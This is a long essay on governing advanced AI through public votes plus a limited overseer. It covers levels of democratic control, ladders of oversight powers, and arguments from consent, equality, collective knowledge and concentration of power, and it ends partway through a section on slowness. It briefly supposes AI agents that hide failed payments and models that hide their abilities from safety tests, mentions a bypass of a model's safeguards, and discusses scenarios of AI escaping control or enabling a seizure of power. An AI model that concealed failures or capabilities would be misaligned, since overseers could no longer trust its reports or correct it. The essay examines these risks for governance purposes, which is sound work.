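# Combining democratic decision-making with limited oversight for governing advanced AI

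## What democratic decisions and limited oversight mean for AI

Some proposals for governing advanced AI split the work between the public and an overseer. The public or its elected representatives make the main decisions. The overseer is a person, body or AI system that monitors those decisions or AI developers, and it may intervene only in ways that a law or charter specifies in advance, such as delaying a release or ordering a shutdown. These proposals usually concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but the same split could apply to less transformative systems.

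Suppose a country's voters approve a law allowing AI agents to sign contracts and move money without a person approving each step. The law caps what an agent may spend, requires the developer to hold a licence, and sets up an overseer. Three weeks before the first release, the overseer's testers find that the agents sometimes hide failed payments. The overseer suspends the release for 60 days and publishes the test results. It has no further powers, so it cannot change the spending cap, the licence terms or the result of the vote. The release goes ahead on day 61 unless the voters or their legislature decide otherwise first.

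The ballot had one question, but governing the agents takes four decisions, and someone must be responsible for each: whether to build the system, which values and limits it should work under, who gets access to it, and when to stop it in an emergency. The voters in the example decided whether to build it but settled the limits only in part. Their law doesn't cover what an agent should do when its owner's instructions would cheat a supplier. The developer has to train the agent to do something in that case, so the developer will decide if nobody else does. The law also doesn't settle access. The licence binds the company that makes the agents, but the law does not make clear whether a foreign bank or a fifteen-year-old may run one. In an emergency, the overseer can delay a release, but nobody is responsible for switching the agents off if they start emptying accounts six months later.

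Mistakes about who can access a model can be the hardest to undo. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* that Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make up the trained model) with academic researchers and others case by case, to prevent misuse. A week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Once people have copies, it is too late for a public vote to restrict the model or for an overseer to suspend it.

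### What "democratising AI" can mean

People who talk about democratising AI often conflate these decisions. Seger and colleagues found that the term has four meanings: spreading the use of AI, widening the circle of people who develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing influence over its governance, meaning decisions about "if, how, and by whom" AI should be used, developed and shared. Companies often mean spreading its use. Microsoft spoke of taking AI "from the ivory towers" to everyone, and Stability AI promoted its image generator as a tool for billions of people.

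Wide access to AI can conflict with democratic governance. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which help a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers but which other people could repurpose to find new toxins. A public that understood this might well vote to deny most people access to such a tool, and that decision would still be democratic.

Democratic control means the people affected, or their representatives, make decisions that bind those who build and use AI. Democratic input is weaker, because a company or government consults the public but sets the questions and makes the decision itself.

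*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale that helps to distinguish public input from public control. It measures how much power a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, has handed to a democratic process in a given field. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public makes recommendations, but the company chooses when to ask for them and on what questions. At level 2 the public process makes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. From level 3 the decision binds the company, provided it is feasible and within the remit. Level 4 adds automatic triggers, so the company can't prevent a vote by declining to call one. At level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how such processes run. Level 1 is therefore input, and control starts at level 3. Level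 2 falls between them, and its worth depends on how freely the company can use its veto.

The vote on the agents is at level 3. It would reach level 4 if the law triggered a new vote whenever, for example, a developer wanted to double the spending cap, and level 5 if the voters could also change the overseer's powers. One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company whose release decisions are at level 2 while the rules for its model's behaviour are at level 4. It therefore makes sense to ask about each of the four decisions separately. They also warn against moving up the levels too fast, because a binding process with ill-informed or unrepresentative participants can commit everyone to a bad decision.

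The best-known experiments by AI companies have gathered public input. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on how AI models should behave. The Odyssean Institute, which designs citizen deliberation processes, objects that the teams' role was purely advisory and that the experiments had no connection to the company's main release decisions. It compares the programme to market research. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI went somewhat further. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system, Anthropic trained a research model on a lightly edited version, and one of the clauses was later used to train a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues regard such efforts as practice for something stronger. They may be right, but a level 1 process does not oblige a company to move to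 level 2.

### How much an overseer may do

An overseer's powers can also run from very little to nearly everything. It helps to picture them as a ladder with six rungs.

1. The overseer advises, and anyone may ignore the advice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a case from the courts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, so long as the score informed the sentence and did not determine it.
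2. The overseer demands reasons. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to the member states. If parliaments with a third of the allotted votes do so within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the draft, though it may then keep every word.
3. The overseer delays, as in the 60-day suspension.
4. The overseer vetoes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft US bill that would give the federal government this power over AI models.
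5. The overseer halts something already running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or restrict a model. A company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.
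6. The overseer acts alone, making rules or taking measures of its own choosing. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority in an extreme emergency, for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution.

Oversight is limited when its subject, triggers, permitted actions and duration are restricted and it can be overruled. Advising, demanding reasons and delaying can easily meet this definition, since the public's decision still takes effect eventually. But a delay that the overseer can renew indefinitely amounts to a veto, and a veto meets the definition only if somebody answerable to the public can overturn it, for instance by calling a second vote. Otherwise the first vote is no longer binding, and it drops from level 3 to level 2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. Their scale describes a veto held by a company, but who holds it makes little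 difference to the voters.

A halt interrupts something that people may already depend on, so it needs a stated trigger and should lapse unless a democratic body confirms it. An overseer that acts alone exceeds its role, because it is then making the decisions it should be watching over. This was true even of the Roman dictator, whose office was limited to six months and a set purpose but had full authority within those limits.

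Even a narrow order can have wide effects. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Roll Call reports, so all users lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month. The Lieu–Moran bill has a different weakness, which is that it lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. Homeland Security would therefore have the power to order a shutdown and also define when it could use that power.

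### Neighbouring arrangements

Under pure majority rule, the agents in the example go on sale on schedule, with the hidden payments still in place, unless a new majority forms within three weeks. Guardianship is rule by those thought to know best, without control by the governed. The political theorist Robert Dahl is its most thorough modern critic. Guardians would release the agents if they liked them and ban them if they didn't, without a vote in either case.

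Ordinary expert regulation is easier to confuse with the combination of public decisions and a limited overseer. Under expert regulation, a legislature gives an agency a broad mandate and the agency writes the detailed rules, so officials, rather than the public, would have chosen the spending cap. Rost's model case is the independent central bank, which sets monetary policy while legislators question its leaders, appoint their successors and occasionally change its mandate. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, wants more public involvement than that and proposes a hybrid in which citizens deliberate with the help of experts. A country could have both experts who advise citizens while they are deciding and an overseer who comes in afterwards, with a power to interrupt that advisers lack.

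A human operator who supervises a single AI system has yet another role. The operator works for whoever runs the system and checks that it behaves as its owner wants. Judging whether the public should have allowed such systems is not part of the job. The Lieu–Moran bill would give operators a tool by requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful models, and would make the government an overseer by letting it order a shutdown.

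Sung Jun Han, whose 2025 taxonomy Rost summarises, sorts AI governance along two axes: whether the process is democratic, and whether the result is binding. The arrangements fall out roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Democratic? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure majority rule | Yes | Yes |
| Guardianship | No | Yes |
| Ordinary expert regulation | Only through the legislature that created the agency | Yes |
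| Operator of one AI system | No | Yes, for that system |
| Public consultation by an AI company | In part; the company picks the questions | No |
| Public vote with a limited overseer | The vote, yes; the overseer's order, only through the law that created the overseer | The vote, yes; the order, for 60 days |

The combination does not fit into one box, and Han's axes have no place for an order that binds people for two months and then lapses. Rost has a related difficulty classifying a more extreme case, "bounded superintelligent authority". This is a defined governing role for a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human institution in nearly every field. Rost puts the role in the binding, non-democratic box, where Han sees the most pressing problems. Yet Rost's definition requires that human institutions be able to suspend or dissolve the role, and that it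 come up for reauthorisation at regular intervals. Whether this makes the role partly democratic depends on whether one looks at who authorises it or how it reaches each decision.

Rost's five conditions also limit such a system less than the word "bounded" suggests. They confine it to a domain, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties, but don't specifically restrict what it may do there. A system could meet all five and still be on the top rung of the ladder, acting alone within its domain.

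### An early dispute over who should decide

The argument over who should make these choices is more than twenty years old. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group, had argued that AI needed no government regulation because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make it safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) replied that the choice would belong to the owners of the largest systems, not the researchers. Corporations would give their systems the goal of profit, governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power, and only a strong public movement working through elected government could force them to protect everyone's interests. Hibbard's plan included an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, so it was closer to regulation under democratic control than to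 government by referendum. In the later *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard remained more worried about the political problems than the technical ones. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, which also floated an AI "Singularity Steward", Goertzel (2004) addressed the narrower question of which ethical principle should guide humanity's approach to superhuman AI. Goertzel was "not so sure" that Hibbard's American-style democratic process was the best way to choose the principle, but was just as unwilling to leave the choice to one person or a tiny research team. Goertzel hoped to rely on the collective wisdom of a broad group, but left the question of how it would reach a decision for another essay.

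## Arguments for democratic control of a transformative technology

Hibbard wanted elected governments to control advanced AI because companies and armies would give it selfish goals. That reason would not apply to a well-meaning company, but other arguments for public control would. These are based on the consent of the people at risk, equality, the knowledge spread across a large public, and the danger of concentrated power.

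### Consent

The argument from consent runs roughly as follows.

1. Building superintelligence could do harm that nobody can undo, up to and including human extinction.
2. Nearly everyone would bear that risk, including people who have no part in building the system and no way of avoiding it.
3. It is wrong to impose a grave and irreversible risk on people without giving them a say.
4. A few companies are now deciding whether to build it without giving them one.
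5. So nobody should build it until the public has agreed.

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as the median human at any cognitive task. They object that the debate has focused on guardrails and skipped the earlier question of whether to build such a system at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also consider democratic input insufficient, because once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, "those billions will ultimately set the agenda".

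The best-known demand for public consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with signatories as varied as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral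 Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The total has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Under the Statement, neither scientists nor a referendum could lift the prohibition alone. This division of labour is sensible because scientists may be able to estimate the chance of losing control of a system, but they have no special authority on how large a chance is worth taking for faster cures. But the Statement has no test for "broad" or "strong", and it doesn't specify who would declare that the conditions hold or which public must agree.

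A US poll that the institute released with the Statement gives some evidence of what people want. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because 36% of the sample did not endorse waiting for the scientists. A poll is also a weak kind of consent, since the respondents had no power to decide anything and no particular reason to study the question first.

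Waiting also imposes risks, which is a harder problem for the argument. If delaying superintelligence delays a cancer treatment by ten years, the patients who die in that time will not have consented to the delay, and their deaths are irreversible. Consent also can't work here as it does in medicine, where each patient may refuse. Nobody could build anything risky if any one of eight billion people could refuse on behalf of all, while majority rule would make the minority live with a danger it voted against.

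Defenders can reply that people have a right to a say but not to a personal veto, as with other collective dangers such as war. They can add that building an uncontrollable system is a bigger mistake than waiting too long. A society that waits can change its mind next year, though people will die because of the delay, whereas one that builds such a system may never get to reconsider anything. People do seem to have a right to a say, but the reply gives less support to the view that the public should vote no. Lazar and Pascal themselves discuss a yes vote, in which case they want publicly funded AI development alongside private development.

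### Equality

People can all have a say in how AI is governed without having an equal say. A country could, for example, give its computer scientists ten votes each. One argument for an equal say comes from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can see for themselves.

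1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so the arrangements that people have to share should advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what is good for them, understand their own lives better than other people's, and are prone to mistake their own interests for the general interest.
3. So a ruler who sincerely tries to treat everyone equally will do it by the ruler's own lights, and the rest have no reliable way to check.
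4. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can check.
5. Transformative AI would reshape arrangements that people have to share, such as work, schooling and defence.
6. So people should have an equal say over it.

The developer of the contract-signing agents might train them to drive very hard bargains with small suppliers. A supplier who loses money can't tell whether the developer weighed the suppliers' interests fairly or never thought of them. If the suppliers had voted on the bargaining rule and lost, they would at least know that their votes had counted as much as the developer's. Generous treatment wouldn't give them that equal say. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that spreading access to AI only partly realises democratic ideals, because a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern is central to democracy.

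Christiano's argument also limits what a majority may do. A majority that strips some people of the vote or their basic liberties openly treats them as inferiors, and for Christiano it loses the authority it derived from equality.

Citizens of a democracy already have equal votes in electing a legislature, which sets up agencies that can regulate AI. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich 2022) makes five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich argues that this demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a need for legitimation, and that it is redundant, because wider participation overlaps with existing institutions. Participation also uses up resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and the demand is morally short-sighted, because popular participation creates new oversights and moral problems.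 Finally, he argues that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The redundancy objection is strongest against the equality argument, and the objection about resources adds to its force. If every important AI decision had its own public meeting, people with free evenings would have more influence than people with two jobs, and the result could be less equal than an ordinary election. For partly similar reasons, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight. It argues that wide participation could be expensive, slow and a heavy burden on citizens, but allows that AI might make it much cheaper.

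Himmelreich objects to broad participation, not to democratic control as such, which includes decisions by elected representatives. The claim of redundancy also depends on what existing institutions cover. It is plausible for a program that screens job applicants, since employment law and labour inspectors already exist, but much less so for the decision to build superintelligence, which regulators in most countries have no power to make. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight initially plausible sceptical arguments are misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

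### Knowledge

The equality argument would hold even if the public chose badly. A bolder claim is that the public would tend to choose well.

1. Some decisions about AI are better than others, however people vote.
2. Under the right conditions, a large and varied group finds the better option more reliably than a small or uniform one.
3. The people who now make these decisions are few, and they have similar training and similar commercial interests.
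4. So the public would probably decide better than they do.

Two mathematical results support the claim about large and varied groups. The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and their votes are independent, so that knowing whether one voter is right tells you nothing about the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

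P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance rises with *n* and approaches certainty. It is like tossing a coin with a slight bias towards the truth: a few tosses may mislead, but over thousands of tosses the bias almost always shows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the result reverses, and the majority is right about 16% of the time.

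The diversity prediction theorem is about estimates of a number. Take a group's average guess. Its squared error equals the average squared error of the members, minus the variance of their guesses:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²,

where θ is the truth, the sᵢ are the guesses and *c* is their average. Say the truth is 10 and three people guess 4, 10 and 19. Their average is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 81, which average 39. The squared distances from 11 are 49, 1 and 64, which average 38. And 39 − 38 = 1. This is an identity, true of any set of guesses, and it means the crowd can never do worse than its members do on average. It can easily do worse than the best of them. The person who guessed 10 was exactly right.

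The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, traces the case for majority rule as a way of reaching accurate decisions back to Condorcet. *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a discussion of her book *Democratic Reason*, says the book applies the wisdom of crowds to politics and lists the diversity prediction theorem among its foundations. In the book, Landemore, who has since proposed public deliberation about AI, argues that a democratic procedure is likely to beat any undemocratic one, including "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) traces much of this argument to studies by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which purport to show that a group benefits more from variety in how its members solve problems than from their average ability. Their theorem can't apply when there are only two options, so it doesn't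 support using a yes-or-no vote to decide whether to build a system.

Shared errors weaken Condorcet's argument more. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in the sense his argument requires, because they may have read the same misleading report. If half a country asks the same AI model how risky superintelligence is, those people may all pick up the same mistake.

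Suppose the available evidence is sound four times in five, and voters are then right 65% of the time. One time in five it misleads, and they are right only 15% of the time. On average each voter is still right 55% of the time (0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 15%), but the size of the electorate soon stops helping:

| Number of voters | Majority right: independent votes, each right 55% of the time | Majority right: independent votes, each right 45% of the time | Majority right: 55% on average, but shared evidence misleads one time in five |
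|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

With a hundred million voters, the last column would still be 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states more generally that a very large group is only about as reliable as the facts and influences its members share. Shared influences can also distort estimates. If a false news story pushes each of the three guesses up by 6, to 10, 16 and 25, their diversity stays at 38, but the average error rises from 39 to 87 and the crowd's error from 1 to 49.

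The best reply is that experts share errors too. Researchers at a handful of companies read the same papers and stand to gain from the same product launches, so a vote among them may be less independent than a vote among nurses, farmers and accountants. This is a fair point against rule by experts, but it justifies confidence in the public only if its members draw on different sources and are right more often than not. They may well not be right that often on a technical question, such as whether a safety test would detect a model hiding its abilities. The encyclopedia also notes that adding less competent voters can make a group worse, because their mistakes may outweigh the benefit of numbers. It reports a response by the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are. People left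 out could therefore reasonably object to being ruled by the rest, but this argument relies more on equality than on Condorcet.

Jury theorems concern how likely a group is to choose the correct answer, so they apply only to questions that have one. Whether particular AI agents hide failed payments is such a question, but how much risk a faster economy is worth may not be.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend democracy and markets for the far future, yet they expect the knowledge argument to weaken because pooling everyone's votes adds less as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. They put more weight on error correction: voters can notice that things are going badly and throw out whoever is in charge, without having to recognise the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because there will be more uncertainty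 about policy and because a long-lived dictator could keep bad policies in place for longer. Error correction is a good argument for letting voters repeal the law on the contract-signing agents, but a poor one for letting them take a first step that they could never reverse, because the public would need to be right beforehand.

An AI might eventually predict the results of policies better than any electorate. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue accepts that the usual objections to epistocracy (rule by the most knowledgeable, which is similar to guardianship) may fail against an AI ruler. He still opposes AI rule because a people ruled this way would lose the chance to achieve anything morally worthwhile together. It is an open question whether that loss would outweigh a great many lives saved by better policy.

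### Concentration of power

A fourth argument is that superintelligence could take away voters' power to remove whoever is in charge.

1. Elections, courts and rights last because no person or group is strong enough to defeat everyone else.
2. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat everyone else.
3. Everyone else would then keep their votes and rights only for as long as the controller allowed it.
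4. Nobody should have that kind of power over others, even if they never use it.
5. So the public should control whether and how anyone builds a superintelligence, while it still can.

The premise about unused power expresses an ideal that political philosophers call non-domination, which is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. By this standard, a person with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time.

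*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president can send the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence can defeat the army. Congress can order DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA can refuse. According to the essay, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, and solving the technical problem of making AI do what its controller wants doesn't help. The essay describes two possible ways to avoid this outcome. AI might improve slowly, with control spread so widely at each stage that no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the last. Or the superintelligence might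 refuse any order to violate people's liberties, but then nobody could override it on that point, and its designers couldn't fix a mistake in how they specified what it should protect.

Critics replied that "by strong default" overstates the case. Dozens of serious developers are competing in rival countries, which looks more like the start of a messy balance of power than of a monopoly. Military superiority doesn't guarantee political control either, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A would-be dictator needs people to run the data centres and supply them with power, and those people can leak, sabotage and defect. Several commenters brought up nuclear weapons, and one pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over the country. The same commenter argued that officials would notice a project on its way to decisive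 power and step in. Goldstein and Salib also observe that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies.

How well these replies hold up depends on how capable the system is. Oppenheimer could not have governed the United States with a bomb, because a bomb can't police a city, collect taxes or find a conspirator. A superintelligence could perhaps do these things. The points about defection and running data centres also assume that humans still do the work, so they weaken as AI takes over more jobs. Competition between developers is a better reply, because several superintelligences could keep one another in check. But five companies that restrain each other could still leave everyone else with no say. So the essay has not shown that dictatorship is the default, but a substantial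 chance of losing self-government for good would be reason enough to want a say in advance.

The public could lose its influence even without a dictator. Goldstein and Salib discuss two models of why rulers serve the public. In selectorate theory, a leader who needs the support of half the electorate finds it cheapest to provide public goods such as roads and schools, while one who needs only a few generals pays them directly. In a model by Acemoğlu, one of the Statement's signatories, and James Robinson, elites extend the vote because the poor might revolt, and a mere promise to share wealth would lose its credibility once the danger had passed. In both models, the public benefits because rulers need its support or fear it, and both reasons may disappear if AI can replace soldiers and workers.

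Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether the risk of revolution will fall. New technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, so leaders could have more to fear from them, though cheap weapons for everyone are not an attractive basis for democracy. AI agents with aims of their own might also press for a share. Citizens who owned AIs could refuse to pay taxes on them, much as workers can strike, but this gives the public bargaining power only if ownership is widespread.

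The concentration argument also applies to democratic governments. If a superintelligence frees its controller from every check, an elected government that controlled one would no longer answer to voters. The argument therefore supports a public decision before anyone builds such a system, but it gives much less assurance about democratic control afterwards. People might also give up control voluntarily, without anyone seizing power. Lazar and Pascal expect strong pressure to hand AGI more and more of the work of government because it would do the work better, until it was setting society's priorities as well.

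### Majorities and "deep democracy"

A follow-up essay, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers wide access to AI as a safeguard. Developers would give everyone a capable AI assistant, improve it only slightly, give everyone the new version, and repeat. A developer that kept a new version for itself would then face the combined force of all the old ones. The essay gives this a 1–10% chance of overcoming a developer's refusal to share, doubts that it would help against people using their AIs to attack others, and prefers an international treaty to pause development. It also rejects the idea of a single superintelligence that obeys majority votes, borrowing the term "homogenizing democracy" from Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* The term refers to the belief that the majority holds the true values and that society should push everyone else to go along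 with them. In a pluralist democracy, by contrast, Christians may be the majority and still not force others to attend church.

Deep democracy is an attempt to let the public guide AI without letting majorities override minorities. Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025) proposes aligning AGI to "a process that is arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning everything a person cares about and how much they care about it. Majority rule can give 51% of voters everything they want and the other 49% nothing. Under deep democracy, outcomes would depend on how many people care about something and how strongly, so even very unusual values would get some place in the future. John also sees this as a hedge against moral error, because if most people are wrong about what matters, the few who are right still shape part of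 the future.

Critics objected that the proposal is underspecified. Hardly anyone would oppose a system that responds fully to everyone's values, but any actual procedure has to balance some people's values against others'. It is also unclear who would adopt it. AI companies sell many versions of their models for many purposes, and there may never be a single AGI whose values somebody has to choose. One critic suggested that trade already achieves much of what John wants, since it lets people put their resources into whatever matters most to them, if wealth is spread fairly evenly.

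John points to quadratic voting, in which extra votes on the same issue cost progressively more, and to bargaining theory. A standard option from bargaining theory is the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together how much each person would gain from an option compared with a baseline, and selects the option with the largest product. A person who would gain almost nothing lowers the product, so the method tends to avoid options that leave somebody out.

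However, its result can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between two policies. Compared with carrying on as now, policy A is worth 1 point to Ana and 6 to Ben, while policy B is worth 3 points to each. Multiplying each policy's points gives 6 for A and 9 for B, so B wins. Now take the worst possible outcome as the baseline, and suppose that Ana considers it 50 points worse than the present and Ben only 1 point worse. Policy A scores 51 × 7 = 357 and policy B scores 53 × 4 = 212, so A wins, even though Ana's and Ben's preferences are the same as before. Somebody would have to choose the baseline before the bargaining began, and John's proposal includes no rule for choosing it.

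## Arguments for adding an overseer to democratic decisions

Goldstein and Salib value democracy largely because voters can notice a mistake and remove whoever made it. The argument for an overseer begins with mistakes about AI that might leave voters no chance to do that.

1. A democracy can make mistakes about AI that nobody can undo.
2. Its ordinary procedures will sometimes fail to prevent such a mistake in time.
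3. An overseer with a few limited powers could prevent some of these mistakes.
4. The overseer would add less risk than it removed.
5. So a democracy should have one.

Goertzel's case for an "AI Nanny", an AI that would hold back dangerous technologies, starts from similar premises.

Some mistakes are irreversible, but most decisions about AI can be undone. The voters who approved the contract-signing agents can change the spending cap whenever they like. But they can't recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them, and they may be unable to do anything about a system that has escaped human control. Too much caution can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a cure. An overseer that can only delay or halt decisions can't prevent that harm and could make it more likely. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to add such an overseer only where going ahead too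 soon would be worse than waiting too long.

The overseer can prevent harm only if it learns of the danger, acts before the step is final, and gets the developer to obey. Somebody then has to use the time gained to inform voters. If they know no more at the end of the 60-day suspension than at the start, the same agents will probably go on sale with the same fault.

Whether the overseer removes more risk than it adds depends partly on how often it would prevent a disaster and how bad that disaster would be. Suppose one release in a hundred would do irreversible harm, and the overseer would catch half of these. It would then prevent one disaster in every 200 releases. The overseer is worth having if the harm it does over those 200 releases, including false alarms and any abuse of its powers, is less than the harm of that one disaster. Almost any overseer would meet this standard if the disaster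 were human extinction, but it might not if the disaster were a fraud that emptied some bank accounts.

Abuse is the hardest of these drawbacks to estimate. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy as the least dangerous political order because it is the one that a particular class, group or individual is least likely to capture. An overseer has a small staff, which makes it easier to capture than an electorate. A developer that won over five officials could get its rivals' releases suspended one after another while its own went ahead. The power to halt releases could decide the winner of a close race between developers, even though it seems modest compared with the power to make laws.

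The dispute is mostly about whether democratic procedures fail. Critics argue that voters know too little, decide too slowly, are easy to manipulate, have little control over economic power, and may harm minorities. None of these problems justifies a new overseer if a better procedure, a fixed right or a court would deal with it.

### Low public knowledge

The philosopher Jason Brennan has made the best-known recent case for epistocracy. It starts with juries.

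1. Nobody should have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or convicted out of prejudice.
2. Brennan explains this by a "competence principle", which *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?* quotes. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.
3. Electorates make decisions with these effects.
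4. Many voters are ignorant or irrational about politics.
5. So it is unjust to subject people to such an electorate if a more competent arrangement is available.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan argues that if some form of epistocracy, despite its flaws, would work better than democracy, people should adopt it. A country might give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, or let only those people vote. It might instead keep universal suffrage and add an "epistocratic veto", a council of knowledgeable people who can strike down laws but can't make any. The council is the closest of these to a limited overseer, though it would be much more powerful than the one in the example because it could block a law on any subject.

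Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, doubts that voters' poor quiz scores show that they make bad decisions. Parents also do badly in polls about raising healthy and educated children, but may still make good decisions. *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that epistocracy can't work because nobody can identify the politically competent. This seems especially true for AI, since a test on the constitution wouldn't reveal who is good at judging the risks of a new model. Ter-Minassian adds that many questions about AI concern its effects on things like privacy and jobs, and need less technical knowledge than people assume. If ignorance is the problem, teaching a citizens' assembly is a milder remedy than giving experts a veto.

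But studying hard doesn't help voters if the evidence is secret. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the main one as that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Voters couldn't check that estimate using only what was published.

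An overseer with a right of access could check evidence that the public has not seen. Inspectors with no power to stop anything could also do this, as could an assembly that heard the evidence in private. The public's lack of information is a good reason for inspection, but it supports a power to halt only when there is no time to inform the public first.

### Slowness

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double 2.5 times during a nine-month citizens' assembly, growing about 5.7-fold.

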